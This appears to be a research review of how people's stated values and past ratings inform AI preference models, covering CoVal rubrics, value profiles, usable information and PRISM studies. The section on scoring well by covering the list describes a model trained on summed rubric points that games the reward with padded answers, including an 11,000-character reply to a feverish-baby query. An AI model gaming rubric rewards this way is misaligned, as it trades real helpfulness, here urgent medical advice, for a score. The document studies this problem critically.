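The core version depends on a language model to identify which criteria overlap and which conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the model's quirks can affect the outcome. To guard against this, they used human review and released the full version, so others can check the merging or do it differently.

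Their examples show why such checks are useful. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list includes a criterion to avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes, while the nearest criterion in the core list is to "challenge sexist stereotypes". A response that doesn't mention the stereotype meets the full-list criterion but not the core-list one. The wording may have changed when the criterion was merged with another participant's wish for examples of successful women leaders, but the person who wrote or rated the milder version did not necessarily want a rebuttal.

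Rewording a criterion can also change a response's score. In the list for universal basic income, people gave a negative rating to hinting that poorer people are lazy. Under the full rule, a response loses points for including the hint but gains none for avoiding it. The core version rewords this as an instruction not to imply that poorer people are lazy, so a response that never raises the subject gets a quarter of the available score.

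### When people want opposite things

For the same hiring request, some participants wanted a clear moral objection to discrimination, while others wanted a neutral tone that did not scold the user. Both criteria had positive average ratings, but the core list includes neither, even though people comparing two refusals would probably disagree most about which of these they prefer.

In other cases, the core list includes only one side of a disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the response to stick to the economics and others wanted it to discuss gender equality. The core list includes only the request to discuss gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

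They reply that when people disagree, a low score need not mean a model has failed, since there may be no single standard to meet. They recommend using such cases to find the criteria people disagree about, and reporting results under different weightings or for different groups. The released data make this possible because they record who gave each rating. A researcher could also replace the crowd's mean ratings with one person's ratings and test whether the new scores better predict that person's ranking.

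### Scoring well by covering the list

A model trained on CoVal scores could learn to mention everything on the list of criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn of this, and note that a full score on the universal basic income request would require an overly long answer. They say CoVal is primarily a diagnostic and research tool, and that using the score as a training target without safeguards could also amplify biased or harmful criteria.

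Evidence from medicine supports the warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a score much like CoVal-full's, the weighted sum of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. Training raised the model's score on criteria written for each case from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors wrote and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

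The problem came from adding up the points. Length was not the main cause, because cutting the answers by 42% did not change the second score. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming one more concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore make up for leaving out a decision by adding items that are easy to include.

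Grouping related criteria and giving points only when a response satisfies the whole group recovered about a third of the loss without rewording the criteria. In the brother's loan example, a developer could group A with the avoidance of C, for 22 points, and leave B on its own with 9. A response that meets all three criteria scored 0.52 under CoVal's rule. It would now lose the group's points because it meets C, and earn only B's 9 of the 31 points, or 0.29. The paper's full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points if the response meets it. The full method raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

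The damage varied by subject. In writing and general dialogue, two AI judges given no criteria both preferred the trained model to the untrained one. CoVal's requests are conversational, so training on them might go better than training on medical cases, but some also depend on one decision, such as whether to refuse.

Criteria can also reward the wrong thing because of how people word them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that criteria tied to surface features reward phrasing over intent, and that ambiguous ones make the judge's verdicts noisy. Its rubric writers therefore restate the user's goal before writing any criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on experts' criteria improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. CoVal also has criteria that are easy to meet, such as one asking for at least three conversation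 starters and a short script, which a model could supply without improving the advice.

### CoVal as a diagnostic

People can use CoVal as a diagnostic to see how two models differ. Hitzig and colleagues scored several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found that the "thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, met more of the crowd's criteria than the chat versions. An internal version that more often complies with harmful requests scored lowest.

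One parent asked for help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. GPT-5-Chat did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love, and it lacked the conversation starters and script. Anyone who thinks an AI should not press parents about unconditional love can remove that criterion and score the responses again. GPT-5-Thinking still leads, with three out of three to GPT-5-Chat's two. This check would not be possible if the data recorded only which response people preferred.

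The same example shows that the verdicts also need checking. Both models got credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. But GPT-5-Chat never plainly affirms this in its reply, and its sample script leaves a blank for the family's own belief. The criterion is also in tension with another on the list, that the AI should not express personal opinions, and a parent with traditional beliefs might not want it at all.

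OpenAI changed its written rules, the Model Spec, in response to disagreements it found in the wider survey, but no published work appears to have trained a preference model or an assistant on CoVal. Ye and colleagues, including one of CoVal's creators, reused its requests and responses but did not train a model on them.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also trained models on weighted criteria that people had written for each request, with an average of 10.4 per request in its general-purpose set. The criteria had to be objective, avoid overlap and together cover everything important, a standard that CoVal-full does not try to meet. To find out what CoVal's criteria add, a developer could train one preference model on them and another on the same participants' rankings, then test both on responses to requests that neither model had seen.

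## Measuring how much a written description tells a model

A developer needs a common unit to compare what statements, criteria and past choices add to a preference model. One such unit is usable information, the amount by which a description of a person reduces a model's average error in predicting that person's unseen ratings.

### The formula and the procedure

Error here means the same log loss that developers use to train preference models. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A model that gives each of two replies a 50% chance has a loss of exactly 1 bit, whichever reply the person picks. Usable information is the loss without the description minus the loss with it:

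I(D → Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, D)

X is the item, Y is the person's rating of it and D is the description. H(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that a given family of models can reach from the item alone, and H(Y | X, D) is the lowest it can reach from the item and the description.

The concept of usable information comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). It differs from Claude Shannon's classical measure of information because the amount depends on the reader. An encrypted value statement contains no usable information for a model that cannot decrypt it, and decrypting it raises the amount, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a model that can use only linear relationships, so anything encoded in a more complicated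 way provides little usable information. In a practical example, the past questions that Ma and colleagues pasted into existing preference models helped only after another model had turned them into criteria.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, adapted the formula to human raters. They split the raters evenly into a training group and a test group, and divided each person's ratings into one set for describing the person and another for the model to predict. They then trained two copies of the same model on the training group, one with descriptions and one without, and compared their average losses on the test group. They repeated this with five random divisions of the raters.

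The copy without descriptions also needs training to learn what most people choose. If the researchers had compared a trained model with an untrained one, the measured benefit of the description would have included what the model learned from training. Testing on new people prevents the model from doing well by memorising individuals.

Suppose a developer runs this procedure on pairs of AI responses. The loss is 1.00 bit with no description, 0.97 with each person's value statement, and 0.90 with their past ratings. The statements reduce the loss by 0.03 bits and the ratings reduce it by 0.10, so the statements provide 30% as much information as the ratings.

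A gain of 0.03 bits is large enough to matter. If the model is equally confident about every pair, and its confidence matches its accuracy, a loss of 0.97 bits means it picks the right reply about 60% of the time, and a loss of 0.90 bits means about 68%. The statement therefore provides 30% of the information but more than half of the improvement in accuracy over a coin toss.

A model may react to having a description at all, regardless of what it says. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested for this with an AI evaluator that compared replies written with and without a user's profile. The evaluator preferred the reply written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it could not see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this shift, so the rest, about three percentage points, came from having any profile text. The match between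 user and profile explained 66% of the shift for users classed as expressive and 34% for those classed as silent.

No description can bring the loss down to zero, because people are not fully consistent. In the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank four models after each set of conversations. The highest-rated model also ranked first in only 68.8% of cases. It is therefore fairer to compare a value statement with past ratings than with perfect prediction.

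### Value profiles inferred from ratings

Sorensen and colleagues used the procedure to test whether a short text, which they call a value profile, could replace a person's past ratings. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person may hold. The researchers let the encoder speculate as long as the list is exhaustive, and instruct it to write beliefs general enough to apply elsewhere. Another model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item, and gives a probability for each possible rating.

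The researchers trained only the decoder, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They left the encoder unchanged, partly to keep the profiles readable. Training both together might have produced profiles that helped the decoder predict ratings but that people couldn't understand.

They tested six datasets. Two of them, a set of British political opinions and PRISM, had fewer than 10,000 ratings each and gave noisy results. The other four had between 37,000 and 731,000 ratings each. This table shows the usable information in each description, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles.

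| Dataset | Raters | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings | Share kept by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 10,000 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech judgements | 864 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES (toxicity of AI conversations) | 160 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 4,500 | None available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

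Past ratings carried the most information in all four datasets, and profiles kept over 70% of it. The gap in accuracy between profiles and past ratings was small. On OpinionQA, the decoder predicted 52.0% of answers correctly with no description, 60.3% with a profile and 62.3% with past ratings. On hate speech, the figures were 70.5%, 74.8% and 76.3%.

Demographics gave the decoder almost no information about hate speech or toxicity. They were more informative than the profile on OpinionQA, but mainly because that dataset counts political views as demographics. Ideology alone provided 0.091 nats, while sex, race, education and income each provided between 0.002 and 0.004. Giving the decoder both the demographics and the profile raised the total to 0.158 nats, far less than the sum of their separate contributions, so they contained much of the same information.

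A profile was roughly as informative as eight past ratings on OpinionQA, between four and eight on hate speech and DICES, and slightly more than 16 on ValuePrism.

The 70% figure may be too high. Sorensen and colleagues write that the profiles came from the same ratings that the decoder saw in the comparison. But according to their technical details, the encoder received all the ratings set aside to describe a person, while the decoder received at most 32 of them, or 16 for DICES, where the average person rated about 400 conversations. If those details are right, the encoder often had far more ratings than the decoder, and the profiles kept less than 70% of the information in those ratings.

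ValuePrism calls for separate caution because its "raters" are values, rights and duties instead of people. The researchers treated each one as a rater that judges whether an action is moral, so they had a correct description of every rater, which no human dataset has. That description carried 0.358 nats, more than 32 ratings did. A short text can therefore beat dozens of examples when it names exactly what drives the ratings. But a person's ratings depend on many values at once, along with mood, attention and habit.

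How informative a profile was depended heavily on which model wrote it. On hate speech, profiles by the smaller Gemma model kept 18% of the information in the ratings, those by the larger Gemma model kept 33%, and those by Gemini kept 76%. On DICES, profiles by either Gemma model led to worse predictions than no description. All three models date from 2024, so current models might write better profiles from the same ratings.

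The decoder seemed to respond to the meaning of the profiles. On whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, it gave "immoral" a probability of 94% when the profile put the collective good first, and "moral" 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty. Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini pairs of profiles and pairs of predictions like these, and it matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. They had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, so subtler differences would be harder to match.

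### What people write without help

A language model wrote each of these profiles from that person's ratings. The study shows that text can hold most of the information in someone's ratings, but not whether people would write that text themselves if asked about their values.

Descriptions that users write themselves may be less informative than the encoder's profiles. One DICES profile lists "Inconsistency in application of criteria" and "Possible political bias", which few people would say about themselves. The encoder also received some of the items the person had rated, though none of the items to be predicted. From these it could infer that tolerance for swearing mattered and taste in music did not, which someone answering a general question would have to guess.

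The study contains one direct comparison, because PRISM's participants wrote their own texts, an instruction to an AI and a self-description. Sorensen and colleagues classified these texts as demographics. The instruction carried 0.011 nats of information, the self-description 0.006, an inferred profile 0.020 and eight past ratings 0.009, but the margins of error are too wide to rank them.

OpinionQA offers firmer evidence that people can report something useful about themselves. Its ideology label is also a self-description, though chosen from a list, and it carried more information than four past ratings (0.081 nats). Political labels work well here because the survey asked about politics and many opinions follow party lines. There is no equally well-known label for people who want an AI to criticise their writing but not rewrite it.

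Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) compared self-written text with examples more directly in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*. They asked 153 people to describe the films they like and then name five. Each person later rated 40 films. A language model ranked these films from either the description or the five titles, and the researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it placed the person's favourites at the top.

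For films that people had not yet seen, descriptions scored 0.571 at best and titles scored 0.572. Descriptions took a median of 67 seconds to write, while naming five films took 174 seconds. Results didn't improve when people rewrote their descriptions after looking at their five titles, or when a description of the films they disliked was added.

But neither kind of information helped much. Ranking the films by popularity, with no information about the person, scored 0.534, and random order scored 0.511. The margins of error were nearly 0.04, so there could still be a real difference between descriptions and titles. Films are also an easy case. Everyone knows words such as "comedy" and "horror", and most films fit one of them, but people have no such shared vocabulary for AI responses.

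Few datasets allow this kind of test. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) reports that existing human datasets don't contain both general self-descriptions and reviews of particular items, so the researchers had language models write the self-descriptions by summarising the reviews. This method again measures what a model can extract from a person's judgements. To measure what people can express, a researcher would have the same people write a statement and then rate a few dozen pairs of responses. The researcher would then give the decoder the statement, an inferred profile and the past ratings, one at a time.

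### Why fine distinctions are costly

Suppose people differ on ten yes-or-no questions about how an AI should behave, such as whether it should sound human and whether it should give its own opinion. Suppose also that people split evenly on each question and that their answers are independent of one another. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely profiles. A value statement that answers three of the questions narrows these to 2⁷, or 128.

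A complete profile contains 10 bits of information, and the statement supplies 3. That leaves 128 possible profiles. Each further distinction halves the number, so it takes seven more to get to one. Typical PRISM participants made about three requests in 40 words, and at that rate they could settle ten questions in roughly 130 words. That length is manageable, but thinking of the right ten questions is harder, particularly when the list of values that researchers used to sort the PRISM statements has about 50 entries.

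Ten well-designed comparisons would be enough to learn the same distinctions from people's choices if people always chose in line with their real preferences. If they do so only 70% of the time, each comparison provides at most 0.12 bits, and a developer needs at least 84 comparisons to collect 10 bits.

A model can predict a choice without the complete profile. Suppose each pair of responses differs on one of the ten questions, and each question comes up equally often. A statement that answers three of the questions then lets the model predict the choice in 30% of the pairs. The model guesses on the other 70% and gets half of them right, so its overall accuracy is 65%. Accuracy is higher if the user writes about the questions that come up most often, and lower if they write about things on which the responses rarely differ.

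The number of distinctions grows quickly if people want different things in different situations. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values that should guide the answer to particular questions. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). If each of the ten questions can have one answer at work and another at home, there are 20 distinctions and more than a million possible profiles.

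A general description of someone's values loses detail about their priorities in specific situations. Yao and colleagues used each participant's answers to a standard values questionnaire to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. Some of the errors may come from the language model that translated people's chosen values into the questionnaire's ten categories.

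Coarse categories have a similar drawback. *PrefReward* (2026) describes a system that personalises text by scoring users on a fixed set of preference labels. The system worked better with 41 labels than with 5 or 10, and the paper suggests that the smaller sets missed differences between users.

### Guessing the rest, and the risk of stereotyping

The count of 128 holds only if the ten answers are unrelated, but values often go together, so a model can predict some of the answers a person left out. Suppose it can predict each of the seven unsettled answers with 90% accuracy from the three that the statement settles. Each then has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty instead of 1, for a total of 3.3 bits. That is equivalent to about ten equally likely profiles instead of 128.

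Sorensen and colleagues found signs of such patterns when they sorted raters into groups. From 100 value profiles, they picked a few that together best predicted everyone's ratings, then assigned each person the one that fit their past ratings. Two profiles can make only one yes-or-no distinction between raters, yet they kept 60% of the information in the ratings on DICES and just over half on OpinionQA. The DICES profiles mostly separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from those with a low tolerance. On OpinionQA, one group was almost entirely conservative and the other mostly liberal.

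With eight profiles, equivalent to three yes-or-no distinctions, the share rose to 93% on DICES and 77% on OpinionQA. But it reached only 46% on hate speech and 23% on ValuePrism, where two profiles had been no better than none. So three well-chosen distinctions can be nearly enough for some subjects but far too few for others. Nobody has established which kind of subject AI preferences are more like, because the PRISM results are too noisy.

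Guessing from correlations helps on average but can be badly wrong about individuals. In the example with seven guesses, the model gets all seven right for only about 48% of people, if its errors are independent. The people it gets wrong are those who combine values in unusual ways, such as a religious conservative who enjoys crude jokes. If the model predicts that this person wants clean language, it will keep choosing replies they find dull.

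Usable information can hide this harm because it is an average. Suppose 100 people write similar statements, and the model infers with 90% confidence that each of them wants clean language. For the 90 people who do, the loss on a choice that depends on language falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits. For the other ten, it rises to 3.32 bits. The average loss still falls by 0.53 bits, so the developer sees a large gain, even though ten people get much worse predictions than a model given no information about them would make.

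Models may also exaggerate how alike people are. When Yao and colleagues had language models play members of each culture, the simulated people varied less across demographic groups than the real ones did. In nearly every culture tested, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves. The simulations also resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. A model that fills the gaps in a value statement this way would tend towards the stereotype of the writer's group.

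Another error is to treat a value that a person never mentioned as one they oppose. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a person's conversations and rates how strongly they express each of ten values. In early tests, the model gave low ratings to values that had not come up. The researchers fixed this by adding a "no data" option. They also had the model report how clearly the conversation showed each value, so that weak evidence would count for less in the final profile.

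*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) studies how models invent facts about users. The researchers give a model a few facts about a user and ask it, for example, to describe the user's home or guess what stresses them most. An AI judge then lists every claim the reply makes about the user and checks each one against the known facts. A developer could apply the same check to the reasons an AI labeller gives, and flag any label that depends on a wish the user never expressed.

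Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their method, because several values can explain the same ratings and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting users edit their inferred profile or write their own, which would also give users control over what it reveals. They also suggest calculating the loss for each rater to find people whom no profile describes well, though a high loss can also mean that someone rated carelessly.

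## Whether stated values predict what people choose

A value statement can contain usable information about a person yet do little to predict which AI response they will choose. PRISM participants said what they wanted before they rated anything, so their statements can be checked directly against their ratings. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared the wishes of 1,396 participants with their ratings of 29,347 responses. They compared ratings only between replies to the same message from the same person, so neither the conversation's subject nor a person's tendency to rate high or low could distort the results.

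### What people rewarded

The researchers measured 12 features of each response's text. They chose seven to match qualities the survey asked about. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words as a sign that a response was informative, and words such as "risk" and "caution" as a sign that it was safe. The other five, which included length and the use of lists, had no counterpart in the survey.

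Length had the strongest link with ratings. With other measured features equal, people rated a response 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale when it was one standard deviation longer than another, which is a typical difference between replies to the same message. The difference was 3.7 points for closeness in meaning to the user's request and 1.9 for lists and headings. Phrases typical of refusals lowered ratings by 2.1 points, and phrases urging caution made almost no difference. People favoured longer replies even though PRISM's researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words. Longer replies may contain more useful material, so this doesn't show that people like length for its own sake.

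Chen and colleagues also checked whether people who gave a quality higher priority in the survey gave higher ratings to replies that showed more of it. With the text measures, the average effect was 0.08 rating points, which could be due to chance. They then replaced the text measures with other participants' impressions of each model. People who prioritised factuality, for example, gave higher ratings to replies from a model that others had found factual. The average effect across the seven qualities rose to 0.93 points. The effect vanished when the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and impressions, such as by pairing a priority on factuality with impressions of creativity.

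The count of numbers and capitalised words in a response hardly predicted whether people found it factual and informative, but the response's length did. A developer who used the count to measure informativeness would wrongly conclude that people who ask for informative answers don't choose them.

Impressions of a model are also an imperfect measure. They describe a model's replies in general, so they cannot show whether a particular reply was factual. They average many people's opinions, which makes them steadier than a text measure of a single reply. The models that people found factual were also mostly the ones they found helpful and fluent. When the researchers removed this shared impression of quality, the effect fell to 0.29 points but was still too large to put down to chance.

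### Requests for shorter or longer answers

The survey never mentioned answer length, but participants could raise it in the feedback they wrote after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback with a set of rules and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones.

People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when they rated responses. The researchers estimate that asking for shorter answers in all of those other conversations would reduce the reward for length by about 6.2 points, enough to cancel the usual 5.6. The link still held, at 3.5 points, when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The relative priorities people set with the sliders did not detectably predict how much weight they gave length.

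A concrete request for something visible was therefore more informative about length than a ranking of abstract qualities. But people made these requests after reading AI responses, some of which had annoyed them. A general statement asking for "concise" answers, written before the person has seen any, might predict less.

An independent reader's check of a sample suggests that the rules also missed most requests, catching about 22% of those for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones. They often missed indirect wording, such as a wish for more examples. About a quarter of the conversations they flagged contained neither kind of request. These errors could have made the link with ratings look weaker or stronger than it is.

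One puzzling result is that requests about length in the feedback on a conversation showed no link with how much length affected people's choices in that conversation. Perhaps some people pick a long reply, continue with the model that wrote it and only then tire of the length.

### How much the statements improved predictions

To test predictions, the researchers held back some of each person's conversations and had a pooled model guess which of two replies the person had rated higher. It was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added one kind of personal information at a time:

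| Added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Similarity between the reply and the person's instruction to an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Slider priorities, with other people's impressions | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
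| Slider priorities, with text measures | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points is about one more correct guess in every 770 pairs, and even that may be due to chance. The researchers made 12 such comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and none of the information helped, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one interval lay entirely above zero. A better method of learning from everyone's ratings gained more than eight times as much.

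The instructions may predict choices better than the 0.06 points indicate, because a similarity measure is crude. For example, a short reply about pruning roses follows the instruction "keep your answers short" but does not resemble it. In Alibaba's experiment, giving the instructions to OpenAI's o3 model raised its accuracy by almost two points.

People's tastes may differ even though the gains are small. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people put on length varies with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies, other things being equal. These people are hard to identify because participants had a median of only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated,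 with an average correlation of 0.02. In a simulation that gave people real differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was still only 0.04, so even a real and lasting taste is very hard to detect from so few conversations.

### Two years later

The predictions above use a statement and ratings from the same few weeks. If people's wishes soon change, a developer would have to keep asking them for new statements. In the PRISM-X study, 92% of the returning participants still endorsed their old instruction, though almost half edited it. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, but participants who edited changed 121 characters on average, and a typical PRISM instruction is only about 260 characters long.

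Participants saw their old statement at the end of a session that averaged 52 minutes, most of it spent talking to AI models and judging them, and this may have prompted some of the edits. A harder test of stability would have people write a new statement before seeing the old one.

The main experiment compared ways of adapting a model to a person. Each participant had four rounds of conversation, talking to four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 side by side without knowing which was which. The first was the generic model. Kirk and colleagues had trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings with DPO. They trained the third in a similar way, but it also learned a short string of numbers for each participant from that person's ratings. The fourth was a generic model with a text about the participant in its instructions.

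| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Average rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with numbers for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic, with a text about the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The text made the results worse, but this doesn't show that value statements were the cause, because no participant used a model that had received only their statement. For half of the participants, the text listed demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. For the other half, it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from the demographics, the statement, and the person's past conversations and choices. If the profile misled the model, the cause could be any of these sources or GPT-4o's summary of them.

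The average ratings also suggest that the demographic version accounted for most of the drop. It scored 52, while the version with a profile scored 59, about the same as the generic model's calculated average. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between versions minimal and caution that they used small models and did not try to find the best instructions.

The models with a text about the person lost partly because their replies were shorter. Their first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two models trained on ratings. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose a reply by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the models with a text were no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice. Some participants had asked for concise answers in 2023, so a model could have lost because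 it gave them the short replies they had asked for.

Another part of PRISM-X comes closer to testing the statement. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographics, their instruction to an AI and their self-description. It read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. It named the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The participant's own ratings matched their ranking 68.8% of the time, so GPT-4o's improvement over random guessing was about a third as large as that of the ratings. When GPT-4o held its own conversations instead of reading the real ones, it was right 32.3% of the time.

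Without a baseline in which GPT-4o had no information about the person, the statement's contribution can't be determined. GPT-4o was also strongly biased towards whatever it read first. Although the order was random, it ranked the first model best in 33.8% of cases and the last model best in 15.0%. A simulation with less of this bias might have made better predictions from the same statements.

### Readers, emails and lotteries

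Three smaller studies had people both describe their preferences and make choices, which makes it easier to see where the information gets lost.

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 readers. Each filled in a survey and then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs of literary passages, each about 150 words long. The survey asked about reading habits, favourite genres, reasons for reading and the importance of 12 qualities, such as rich characters and surprising plots. Nearly all the questions were closed, so the study tests stated preferences but not free text.

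OpenAI's o4-mini model predicted 61.4% of the choices from the survey answers and demographics. A language model that the researchers trained separately on each reader's own choices reached about 76%, and they advise developers who have the resources for such training to collect choices. But the 76% is too high, because the researchers reported whichever of ten training rounds did best on the test pairs. With only ten pairs in each test, luck could add several points. The researchers did not select results this way for logistic regression, a simpler method. Trained on the same choices, it reached 62.4%, one point above o4-mini's result. The true advantage of choices in this study is probably between one and 14 points.

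In Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 people who handle email at work made a total of 750 choices about which of two imagined emails they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards they ranked four possible reasons for their choices, and urgency came first on average, just ahead of the effort of writing the email. Their choices were linked to effort but showed no overall link to urgency. Weighting the reasons by people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on their behaviour.

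This is some of the clearest evidence that people misjudge their own preferences about AI, but the 3.6-point gap amounts to 27 of 750 choices. Nobody in the study was actually short of time. A person facing a deadline might well want help with an urgent email, as participants said they would, and still feel no urgency when reading about one in a survey.

The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang is the best test of whether the problem lies in words or in the people who write them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict 13 new choices for each of 267 people:

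| What Claude knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude had written from their 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| Those 13 choices | 74% |

What people wrote about their values improved predictions about two-thirds as much as their choices did, and two well-selected choices were enough to match the written statements. Claude's descriptions did nearly as well as the choices, so text could hold most of the information in them. People could see all their earlier choices on the screen while writing, but their statements included less of that information than Claude's descriptions did.

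Their instructions were also much shorter, averaging 239 characters, about as long as a PRISM statement, against 1,546 for Claude's descriptions. Some of them may have understood their preferences well but not spelled them out. Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, while the two were equally good for the rest. Among participants for whom one method worked better, only 56% picked it when asked which the AI should use, which is not significantly better than chance.

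Lotteries are simpler than conversations because they differ only in their prizes and probabilities, and everyone prefers more money. People would probably leave out more when describing how an AI should talk to them than when describing how they choose between lotteries, but a model would also need many more examples of their choices to learn those conversational preferences.

### Why words and choices differ

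There are at least five possible explanations for the mismatch, and different evidence would support each one:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| People don't know what drives their choices | The mismatch remains even with good measures and many choices from each person |
| Researchers measure the wrong thing | The mismatch shrinks when they measure qualities as people perceive them |
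| Preferences change with the request | The same person's choices shift in a regular way between kinds of request |
| There is too little data | Predictions improve as each person makes more choices |
| People know but don't write it down | Longer statements by the same people predict better |

The PRISM results give good reason to think that measurement matters, since the same priorities went from useless to informative when the measure changed. Context also matters, as the reward for length grew by 1.7 points in conversations about controversial subjects, where people may expect a fuller answer. A user's stated preference for short answers could therefore predict their choices in conversations about recipes but not in ones about abortion.

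Evidence is mixed on whether people know why they choose what they do. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's accounts of their decisions differed from their actual decisions even when the decisions were stable over time, probably because they named more considerations than they used, which is a milder failing than naming the wrong ones. When people in PRISM gave a quality as a reason for choosing a reply, their answer closely followed how well they thought the reply did on that quality, and had little to do with the reply's measurable features. They seem to know what impression a reply made on them, but not what created it. However, they gave their reasons and impressions on the same page, so they may have tried to make them consistent.

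Some preferences may also be hard for anyone to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million human judgements of creative work, such as votes on short stories and decisions about which papers to publish. They compared models that scored texts against written criteria and programmed checks with models that also learned directly from the texts and judgements. In mathematics, coding, law and journalism, the criteria and checks accounted for at least 85% of what the fuller models could predict. The share was lower in creative writing and peer review, sometimes as low as 61%. The study covers the shared judgements of groups, and its criteria came from algorithms that searched for the best ones. A person describing their own taste in a few sentences would presumably capture less.

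One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Each participant would write a value statement and then choose between the replies in a few hundred pairs. The two replies in a pair would differ mainly in one quality, such as length or frankness, and other readers would confirm that the difference was noticeable. Participants would see some pairs again a month later. If someone asks for short replies but keeps choosing long ones, on every subject and both times, poor measurement, context and a lack of data can't explain it. The researchers could then ask half the participants detailed questions about the same qualities. If the new answers predicted their choices, that would show they had known what they wanted all along. Chen and colleagues propose a similar study, but nobody appears to have run one yet.

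### Which should count when they conflict

If the experiment finds that a person asks for one thing but reliably chooses another, a developer still has to decide whether to follow the person's stated values or their choices.

Lai and colleagues argue that writing assistants should learn from what users do instead of surveying them. Choices usually predict later choices better than statements do, and people make them without extra effort. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a view common in economics that statements tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, while choices involve real trade-offs. For example, many people would write that they welcome criticism, but some of them would give up on their novel after receiving it.

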